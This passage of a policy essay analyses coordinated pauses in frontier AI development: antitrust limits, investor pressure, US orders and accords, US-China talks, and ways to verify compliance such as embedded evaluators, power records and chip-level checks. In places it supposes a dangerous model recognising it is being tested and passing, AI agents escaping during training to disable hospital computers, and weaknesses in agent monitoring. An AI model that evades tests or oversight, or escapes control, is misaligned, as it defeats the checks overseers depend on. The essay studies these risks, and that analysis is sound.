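5. They resume once they meet a standard set beforehand, such as no escapes in 300 attempts. If the true escape rate were 1% or more, a run of 300 without any would happen less than 5% of the time.

The leader is still two months ahead when the pause ends, so it has less reason to hide a bad result. The pause has a defined cause and end, which the 2023 letter lacked. Like the moratorium on recombinant DNA, it covers only work related to the danger.

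However, joint pausing makes false alarms more disruptive, because each one would stop the whole industry. If five companies each run four tests a year, and 5% of tests wrongly show a danger, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Requiring a second, independent test before the other companies stop would reduce that chance to about 5%. Missing a real danger is worse, because no company would stop. This could happen if a dangerous model recognises that it is being tested, since it can then pass the test.

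Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. Companies could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign a contract, hire the same outside auditor to run the tests and call the pauses, or follow a law. Events in the summer of 2026 resembled the voluntary version. The third step partly worked without a contract, since OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar incidents and find them. The fifth step did not work, because each company chose its own standard for resuming. A contract or a shared auditor could set a common standard, but either might be illegal.

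### What competition law forbids

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law since 1890, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat agreements to fix prices or limit output as illegal whatever their benefits, but weigh the benefits and harms of most other agreements. An agreement to delay new models looks like a limit on output.

Safety is a weak defence against an antitrust charge. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that competitors can't justify such a ban by arguing that competition itself is harmful. In an earlier case that is closer to AI, the US government sued the largest American carmakers in 1969 for agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled.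 The carmakers' agreement made the public less safe and an AI pause is meant to make it safer, but the companies would have to convince a judge of that difference.

Antitrust law forbids companies from agreeing to slow down, but a company may pause for its own reasons, even if it has just read that a rival is pausing. Companies can also share safety findings, write common standards through a fair process, and lobby together for a law. They run the greatest legal risk when they agree on release dates or on how fast to train. Signing with the same auditor does not necessarily remove this risk, because courts can treat separate contracts with one middleman as a single agreement if the companies know the others are signing too.

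Within about a week of Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow down, Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. Their complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that some coordination would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paying subscribers, who might get worse products for their money.

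Public calls for an AI slowdown from several leaders do not prove that they agreed to one, and the pauses of 2026 had separate causes and dates. The suit could still discourage coordination. If a court found that an illegal slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $5 a month for a year, the loss would be $600 million, and US law would triple the damages to $1.8 billion. Given that risk, a company's lawyers may advise its leaders to stop talking about a joint slowdown at all. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that some US competition lawyers shared the plaintiffs' concern.

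AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse and argue that companies can hold properly structured safety talks without an exemption. Lawyers have not settled whether they are right. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can already accommodate genuine safety cooperation or whether slowing down together needs special protection.

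Existing antitrust law probably allows companies to share tests and warnings, which are the first half of coordinated pausing. An agreement to stop together is harder to defend. Companies could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it would object, though a favourable answer would not prevent private lawsuits. A broad exemption would be risky because executives who may legally discuss the speed of research can also discuss prices. A narrower exemption, limited to pauses after a failed test and with officials present at the talks, would allow most of the coordination that safety requires and little else. A law requiring the pause would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies would be obeying the law rather than making an agreement with each other.

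### Would a slowdown freeze the leaders' advantage?

The administration's suspicion has some basis in Amodei's argument. He promises that coordinated pacing would give frontier developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A reader at a smaller company could reasonably conclude that today's leading companies intend to stay ahead.

Who benefits from a slowdown depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the leader's models score 100 on some scale and a challenger's score 80. If both may add only 10 points a year, the challenger is still 20 points behind after three years. If both improve at that rate but nobody may go above 110, the leader has to stop after one year and the challenger catches up after three. A ceiling on capability therefore helps challengers, while a limit on growth keeps the leader ahead. The 2023 letter asked for a ceiling. OpenAI's call for limits relative to people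 resembles one, though that ceiling would rise.

Anthropic's waiting period would burden the leading company most, because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A company in second place could use its new model immediately. For this measure, at least, that is a good reply to the charge that leading companies want rules that shield them from competition. Heavy paperwork would burden smaller companies more, since a company with thousands of employees can produce audits and risk assessments more easily than one with fifty. Lawmakers who want to slow the frontier without protecting the leaders could exempt models well below it.

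Leading companies may profit from a slowdown that the public needs anyway, just as an established drug company profits from safety trials that a newcomer can hardly afford. Their self-interest is therefore not enough reason to reject a limit. The limit is justified if it reduces danger enough to outweigh the loss of competition, which it won't do if safety researchers make no use of the time.

### Investors and the stock market

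OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work. Anthropic went public in November and announced its delay later that month.

If a company's sales triple every year and that growth depends on always having a new model, a six-week delay leaves sales about 12% lower than they would have been. Customers who switch to a competitor may never return. Nolan describes the two companies as competing to look the most careful without slowing down so much that customers leave. Gizmodo was more sceptical about Anthropic's August statement, which called for a coordinated mechanism "as soon as possible". It suggested that such language lets developers champion safety without taking much initiative.

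Anthropic's share price is a small piece of evidence on the other side. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before the announcement, but were up about 8% in early trading on 30 November. One morning's trading proves little, and investors may have been reacting to something else. But it doesn't suggest that they punished the company for a six-week delay, though they might react differently to a year-long one.

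Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh a stated public purpose against profit. This protects directors who choose to slow down but doesn't require them to. Shareholders can still sell their shares and can usually replace directors they dislike. A common limit would ease this pressure because investors would have fewer faster competitors to move their money to.

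Amodei thinks competition can also promote safety. When new employees joined because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies soon take more interest in the practice. Altman's quick promise to follow Anthropic on embedded evaluators fits this "race to the top". But accepting evaluators is a small concession compared with months of delay, and no rival had matched the 14-day wait in the days after Anthropic announced it. Amodei admits that his strategy works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

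### Companies that stay outside

Any group of companies that slows down has a limited amount of time to gain. Suppose its members are L months ahead of the nearest outsider and slow to a fraction s of their normal speed, while the outsider continues at full speed. The outsider catches up after

T = L/(1 − s)

months. By then the members have held back by (1 − s)T months of progress, which is simply L. With a six-month lead, a group that stops completely is caught after six months, and one that goes at half speed is caught after 12. Either way, it has gained six months. The members can choose how to spend their lead but cannot gain more time than the lead contains, unless they are willing to fall behind.

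This is a serious problem for Amodei's hope of gaining a year or two, because a group of companies slowing down together would need to be that far ahead of everyone outside it. The estimate is somewhat too pessimistic, since outsiders who learn from the leaders' models will slow down when the leaders do. In Gan's model of three companies, when one slowed down, the others did too, though by less. Better security also helps, because an outsider who steals a model can immediately erase the lead.

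Google shows how difficult it is to decide which companies the group should include. Senior researchers at Google DeepMind signed the July statement. Yet Constantin reports that, the day before Anthropic announced its waiting period, Google credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. If Google stayed out, Anthropic and OpenAI could gain no more time than their lead over it. Adding Google, Meta and SpaceXAI would still leave out Chinese developers, whom no agreement among American companies can bind.

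## Getting governments to agree

The American and Chinese governments could agree on limits that bind developers in both countries. Governments can also force unwilling companies to slow down, and can permit cooperation that competition law would otherwise forbid. As of early December 2026, the United States had no federal law limiting the pace of AI development and had granted no antitrust exemption for a joint slowdown. Its talks with China had produced a plan for a channel to report accidents.

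A legal limit works only if breaking it costs more than it earns. If a company would earn an extra $2 billion by releasing a model early, and regulators catch half of all violations, the fine has to be more than $4 billion. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets a maximum of $1 million per violation. That may be enough to enforce the law's main requirements, that large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it would not stop a company from training a model worth billions. Governments can deter companies more strongly by keeping the model off the market.

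### The June order and the September accord

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on powerful AI models. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, officials must maintain classified tests of how well models can hack and decide which results make a model a "covered frontier model". They must also design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence. Officials had until 1 August to design the scheme, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

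An earlier draft of the order gave the government 90 days. *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (PPC Land) reports that Trump put off signing that draft after objections from the industry and from David Sacks, an investor who has advised him on AI. The White House denied that it was overseeing AI models at all, saying such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation" (quoted in King & Spalding, *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*).

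Giving the government 30 days of access to a model can delay sales, but it doesn't slow capability research. While officials test the model, its developer can use it to help train the next one. Anthropic's 14-day wait is shorter but restrains research more, because it covers the company's use of a new model to build successors.

The government has gone further than the order suggests. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice. So the US government can stop a release within days.

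Outsiders do not know the rules in the White House's AI framework. In September a group of organisations asked Trump to publish it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about it. This secrecy makes it harder to slow a race, because a company that delays a model can't tell whether its rivals had to do the same, and that assurance is what a company most needs in a stag hunt.

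On 29 September Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for all AI, so the accord mostly concerns models like today's. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

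1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including its ability to help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

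The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and told the companies to police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility. The signatories left open the possibility of making the measures law later.

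None of the four layers directly slows development. They don't limit the size of training runs or the use of AI to build its successors, and they don't require a company to stop, whatever its test results. The accord could still cause delays if an auditor found a serious fault and the directors held the model back until engineers fixed it. But suppose a proper repair takes two months and a quick patch takes a week. The company decides which is good enough, and its competitors may have chosen the patch.

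### Proposals for a binding law

Amodei published his outline for a federal law two months after signing the accord. Only two of its five principles, the speed limit on self-improvement and the pacing of the frontier, would slow development. The other three (risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators) would help people see danger coming.

A speed limit on self-improvement would not be enough alone, because a company barred for now from using its new model to design the next one could still train a larger model with its existing methods. Lawmakers would have to slow that too, and they would first need a way to measure progress. They could, for example, limit how fast the computing power used in the largest training runs grows. If that power normally grows fourfold a year and the law allows only a doubling, a year's growth would take two years. Overall progress would slow by less than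 half, because better methods also make models more capable.

The White House has a different plan for legislation, which would create no new regulators and would override state AI laws, according to *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws. In June, members of both parties circulated another draft, which would set up a federal framework and temporarily override some state laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury. New York and California already have laws on frontier models. A single national rule would be simpler for companies, and only the federal government can make a treaty with China. But if Congress overrode the state laws without putting anything comparable in their place, American developers would have fewer binding duties than they have now.

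The government's objection about free speech is reasonable when a rule concerns what a model may write, but weak when a rule concerns how soon a company may use one model to build another. The economic objection is more serious. Martin cites a projection that investment in AI will reach as much as 2.5% of US economic output in 2027, so a decision that hurt the AI companies would probably affect the whole economy. If a slowdown cut that investment by a fifth, the direct loss could be about 0.5% of output. Officials also fear that China would use a slowdown to catch up, which no domestic law can prevent.

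### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of their regular trade talks, according to a Chinese Commerce Ministry spokesman cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington. In a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

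China's State Council confirmed both points in almost the same words, but with "AI" instead of "SI". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements together. The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

An incident channel could prevent an accidental war. Suppose AI agents from a Chinese company escape during training and disable computers at American hospitals. American officials might mistake this for an attack by the Chinese state, and a prompt call from Beijing could stop them from retaliating. But the call would also reveal something about what Chinese models can do, so Beijing might hesitate to make it. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after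 an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they wanted people to be involved in every military decision that uses AI, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That rule would be valuable for the use of weapons, but it wouldn't affect how fast companies develop AI.

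China's public position has changed little since October 2023, when its Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative. In it, the government called for AI to stay under human control and for the United Nations to take a leading role. It opposed supply-chain barriers, which at the time mainly meant American limits on chip exports, and exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Xi again asked for coordination on safety and for human control in Shenzhen, while Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI.

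China therefore sounds more willing than the United States to accept international rules, but these statements don't commit it to developing AI more slowly, and a country that is behind loses little by asking for coordination. The United States has treated its lead as the reason talks are possible. Bessent said in May that he did not think there would be discussions if China were ahead, and that the United States would set standards and "roll those out to the world", according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

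### How much time the American lead allows

On 3 December 2026, AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. Kimi is the best model that anyone can download and run. If this is the true gap between the countries, American developers could stop completely for about three months before losing the lead.

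The lead works like a budget, and the catch-up formula for companies also fits countries. L is again the lead in months and s the speed of those who slow down, here the Americans. If r is the Chinese developers' speed, also as a fraction of normal American speed, China catches up after

T = L/(r − s)

months. If r is no greater than s, it never does.

| Situation | L | r | s | Months until China catches up |
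|---|---|---|---|---|
| American halt | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Americans at half speed | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 6 |
| American halt, with China slowed by a shortage of chips | 3 | 0.6 | 0 | 5 |
| American halt, with a larger lead | 6.5 | 1 | 0 | 6.5 |
| American halt, after the theft of the best American model | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both at half speed | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Never |

The larger lead in the fourth row comes from hacking ability, where Epoch AI estimated in October that open models were six to seven months behind. The overall lead may also exceed three months, because American companies have stronger models that they have not released. It may be shorter if Chinese companies are also holding back better models.

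Export controls on chips, better security against theft, and keeping new training methods private can all lengthen the time budget. A halt would also slow any Chinese developers who copy American models. But Chinese models that speed up Chinese research would shorten the budget.

Export controls can also make an agreement harder to reach. The United States tightened its limits on AI chips just before the Shenzhen meeting, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted the new limits among the threats to the two countries' truce. Amodei wants to keep the controls while negotiating on safety. That protects the American lead if talks fail, but it asks China to cooperate with a country that is deliberately holding it back. The United States could instead offer to relax the controls in return for limits on training, but it would then have a shorter lead if China broke the agreement.

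Three months is little time for safety research. If the probability of catastrophe is 50%, three months of work would lower it to 48.8% if Bostrom's rate k is 0.1, to 44% if k is 0.5, and to 37% at his fastest rate. If every American developer matched Anthropic's six-week delay, that would use up half of the three months. If the United States acted alone, it would have to fall behind to gain the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

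Whether the United States should risk being overtaken by China during a halt depends on how much more careful American developers are. Suppose an American superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe and a Chinese one a 30% risk, and the Americans have a 90% chance of finishing first. The total risk is 0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 30%, or 21%. A six-month halt might lower the American risk to 15% but cut the chance of finishing first to 40%. The total would then rise to 24%, so the halt would do harm. But if the Americans published their safety research, and Chinese developers used it to lower their own risk to 20%, the total would fall to 18%. Sharing safety research with a rival can make a halt worthwhile even if the rival overtakes.

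This calculation leaves out Amodei's other worry, about what an authoritarian government would do with a superintelligence that obeyed it. Someone who fears that as much as a catastrophe will want to keep the lead almost regardless of the consequences.

A conditional halt would put less of the United States' lead at risk. The United States could stop for one month and extend the halt only if China stopped too. If China refused, the United States would have lost a third of its lead.

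### Shared limits or a ban

If both countries slow down equally, neither spends its lead, provided that each can check the other. The three main designs for an agreement differ greatly in what they ask of a state:

| Design | What it forbids | Who enforces it | What a state gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Nothing | Nobody | Some secrecy about its accidents |
| Shared limits | Progress above an agreed speed, or training above an agreed size | Each government, for its own companies | Speed, and enough secrecy for others to check |
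| Ban on superintelligence | Training above a low limit, and research that would make superintelligence easier to build | An international agency and its member states | The chance to build a superintelligence, and sole control of its large computing clusters |

Amodei and OpenAI both favour some form of shared limits. For example, each government could make its companies wait 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The American and Chinese governments would probably disagree about the type of limit because, as with companies, the leader would prefer a limit on speed and the challenger a ceiling. A limit on speed would even lengthen the American lead, measured in time. Suppose the best American models score 100 on some scale and gain 2 points a month, and the best Chinese models are three months behind, at 94. If both countries may gain only 1 point a month, the gap stays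 at 6 points, but the lead grows from three months to six. A compromise might pair a limit on speed with more chips for China.

Yudkowsky and Soares set out the ban they want in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies their book. The draft defines a superintelligence as an AI so far beyond people that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the draft relies on limits that inspectors can measure. Any development that exceeds the limits without permission from a new international agency, the ISIA, counts as an attempt to build a superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove what a developer intended.

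Their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have proposed limits for an agreement led by the United States and China. The agreement would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many. Anyone with more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep it in monitored buildings. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at typical efficiency, would need about five years to reach the training limit.

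Better training methods would gradually make this limit less effective. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, after three years a run at the limit would achieve what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations, more than GPT-4 needed. The researchers would therefore also forbid work on more efficient training. This may be the hardest part to accept, because governments would have to police what computer scientists study. People could keep using today's AI, but they would give up the medical benefits of a superintelligence, possibly for decades. Bostrom's calculation for people alive now supports a wait that long only when the risk is very high and safety research is slow.

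Some states might refuse to join. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that members might have to destroy an outsider's data centre, with an air strike if nothing else works, even at the risk of war with a nuclear power. They accept this because they believe a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. Someone who thinks the chance of that is 10% could reasonably fear the war more.

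Amodei opposes a halt partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build superintelligence first. That is a good argument against a one-sided halt, but it doesn't apply to a ban that those states also obey. His case against a worldwide ban has to rest on the difficulty of enforcing it, the benefits it would delay, and his belief that companies can build AI safely.

### What nuclear arms control suggests

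Nuclear arms control is the main precedent for hostile states limiting a dangerous technology. It began with small steps. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline. The same month, President Kennedy promised not to test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not. In August the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground.

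Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, most states have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections. In return they get help with civilian nuclear energy and a promise from the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only nine have it today. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. These gains are not permanent, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026.

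Nuclear arms agreements came after the first bombs, but governments would have to agree on superintelligence before anyone builds it. The closest nuclear equivalent was a failed American proposal in 1946 for an international agency to control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union did not trust a rival that would keep its weapons in the meantime, and tested its own bomb in 1949. China could raise the same objection to an American plan that preserved the American lead.

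Controlling AI is also harder in practice than controlling nuclear weapons. Making a bomb takes rare material from large, specialised plants, while the chips that train dangerous models are also used by ordinary businesses, and a thief can copy a finished model. Private companies also stand to earn trillions of dollars from selling AI, an incentive they never had with nuclear weapons.

An agreement on superintelligence should in one way be easier to reach than one on nuclear weapons, because a bomb serves the government that owns it, while no government gains from a machine it cannot control. The United States and China could each have reason to stop without trusting the other, if both believed the danger was real. Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI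 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

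## Checking that others keep to an agreement

Even if both governments fear losing control of AI, neither will slow down for long if it suspects the other of carrying on in secret. How well each can check on the other depends on what the agreement forbids.

### What outsiders can see

An agreement might cover large training runs, the use of new models to build the next ones, research on better methods, and the theft of models. Large training runs are the easiest to detect because they need thousands of specialised chips working for weeks or months in buildings with large cooling systems and power lines. Ten thousand Nvidia H100 chips and their supporting equipment draw about 14 megawatts, roughly as much as 11,000 American homes. Satellites can spot such a building, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers.

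Only someone who can read a company's internal records will know whether it is using a new model to help build its successor, which Anthropic's 14-day wait restricts. Research on better methods is even harder to detect, because it may involve only a few people and some small experiments. Even the owner of a model may not notice its theft, since copying it leaves the original in place. Inspectors can do more about theft by checking a company's security beforehand.

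*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the computing work a developer declares is genuine and within the rules, and that the developer is not doing any large-scale computing work it has not declared.

### Company reports and whistleblowers

The least intrusive method is to ask companies to report on themselves. This costs little, but the company chooses what to include. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a private version, where it called an overall figure above 2 plausible, and that METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement may have been true, but if an agreement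 had required a pause at a factor of 2, outsiders would have needed to know how close Anthropic was.

METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

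Governments could require companies to report more. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would make companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. The US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 that developers report on their most advanced models and computing clusters. The proposal was not yet final when President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

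Whistleblowers can expose a false report. California's 2025 law on frontier AI already protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but they can't say how well the programmes would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If 200 people know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it within a year, the chance that at least one does is 87%, compared with 10% if only 10 people know. These figures assume that people decide independently, but a government that punishes informants could silence all of them at once, so a lack of reports is weak evidence of compliance.

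### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can read the records behind a company's reports. Amodei considers this access the key step in verifying any promise to slow down. He wants evaluators to check that companies keep their safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine both the finished models and how they are trained.

METR had much less power than that in its early work in 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Any of the four could withdraw without the public finding out, and METR tried not to invite comparisons between them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing.

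The terms improved in October. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove certain kinds of sensitive information, and it decides what counts as sensitive.

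METR published its assessment of Anthropic's research speed in November. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to tell readers when Anthropic had removed something and whether a finding depended on it. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers had to take more on trust even though better access had given METR a firmer basis for its judgement. Anthropic also dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its computing power. A limit on capability research would need this kind of check.

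Anthropic has compared the arrangement to the examiners who work inside large banks. The two differ in who holds the power:

| | METR at Anthropic | Federal examiners at a large US bank |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | The company's consent | The law |
| What they can see | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | The bank's books and records |
| What they can do about a problem | Publish it, subject to redactions | Order changes, impose fines or remove managers |
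| What the public learns | Conclusions and some evidence | Very little, because examination findings are confidential |

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has also acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Accountants with comparable ties to a client would normally have to step aside. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it does receive access to models and free use of them.

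Gyges is right about authority, but METR has published findings that Anthropic had reason to dislike. One of these findings was the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). Evaluators can also find problems that a company has missed. A METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its AI agents, and METR reported several new weaknesses. When they began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, but it has since started to monitor those of its most capable models.

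Legal authority would help only if officials used it. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors at the Federal Reserve. They had the power to force changes but did not act in time.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. METR secured about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, teams of six at ten companies would cost $30 million a year. Skilled people are scarcer, and each outside team is another possible source of leaks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key for using public AI models in March and probed its systems in May, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

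Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the science does not yet support talk of "verifying". Companies make few safety claims that anyone can cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model would try to seize control. An evaluator with full access could confirm that a company waited 14 days before using a new model, but not that 14 days were enough. Even simple rules are hard to check if the company is trying to deceive. METR conceded in 2025 that its review practices at the time would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

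Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence. Laws could give evaluators access that a company cannot withdraw. Rival governments would still have to decide whose evaluators to trust.

### Records of chips and power

Governments that don't trust each other's evaluators could compare physical records. Sellers would register each large shipment of AI chips, owners would report where the chips are, and meters would record how much power they use. Inspectors could then estimate how much computing a data centre has done and compare it with the work its owner declares.

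For example, 10,000 H100 chips running for 30 days at 40% of their top speed perform about 10²⁵ operations. If the declared work adds up to 8 × 10²⁴, the owner has to explain the undeclared fifth. But an estimate accurate only to within 10% could be off by 10²⁴ operations, which is the whole training limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's proposed agreement. Inspectors can therefore use power records to detect a huge violation much more reliably than to enforce a low limit.

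Power use does not show what the chips computed. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors also repeat parts of the declared work on a separate computer that both sides trust, and check that the results match. If 5% of the declared segments are false and inspectors repeat 100 chosen at random, they have a 99% chance of finding at least one. If only 0.5% are false, the chance is 39%. Repeating a small sample takes far less computing than repeating a whole training run, but both sides have to build the trusted computer and protect the developer's secrets.

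Owners could add power sensors to existing data centres, which would be cheaper than replacing the chips. But researchers still have to learn to predict how much power a given AI task should use, and to recognise code or data designed to mislead the check. As of July 2025, many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues describe had yet to be built or thoroughly tested.

### On-site inspection

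Inspectors who visit a data centre can count its chips, compare serial numbers with the register, check that nobody has tampered with the meters, and interview staff separately to see whether their accounts agree. Inspections need less new technology than the methods above. But inspectors can't tell what a chip is doing by looking at it, and companies will worry that they might carry secrets to a competitor.

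The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is the obvious model for an agency that would check compliance with an AI agreement. It spends roughly €150 million a year from its regular budget on these checks, less than Anthropic spends on computing power and infrastructure in two days. An AI agency could need more, because AI changes faster than nuclear technology and companies keep building new data centres. Even so, the direct cost would be small compared with the cost of slowing AI development.

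Nuclear inspections also show the danger of checking only the sites a country declares. Iraq accepted inspections in the 1980s while running a secret weapons programme elsewhere, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted stronger rules that let it ask for more information and visit more places. Inspectors under an AI agreement would need similar rights from the start, along with satellite images and national intelligence to help them decide where to look.

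### Hardware that reports its own use

The most intrusive method builds the check into the data centre's equipment. A chip could record traces of its work, protect the record from alteration, and release only the facts that inspectors need. For example, it might confirm that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. Some of the necessary security features are already common because they also protect customers' data.

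Another possibility is to monitor the connections between chips with a device that both sides have examined. The device would record the data passing between the chips and check whether it matches the declared work. Owners could fit some versions to existing chips, but the strongest versions would need redesigned equipment.

Baker and colleagues conclude that chips with built-in checks could leave the smallest margin of error but pose severe security problems. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust a reporting feature designed by an American company, and vice versa. Both sides would need a way to confirm that a finished chip matches its published design, which is an open research problem. A system that could also switch chips off would give enormous power to whoever controlled it, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

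Replacing chips takes time too. If every chip sold from 2028 had these features, and the world's computing power doubled each year, older chips would provide only an eighth of the total by 2031. But those older chips would still provide as much computing power as the whole world had at the start of 2028, so the agreement would need another way to check them.

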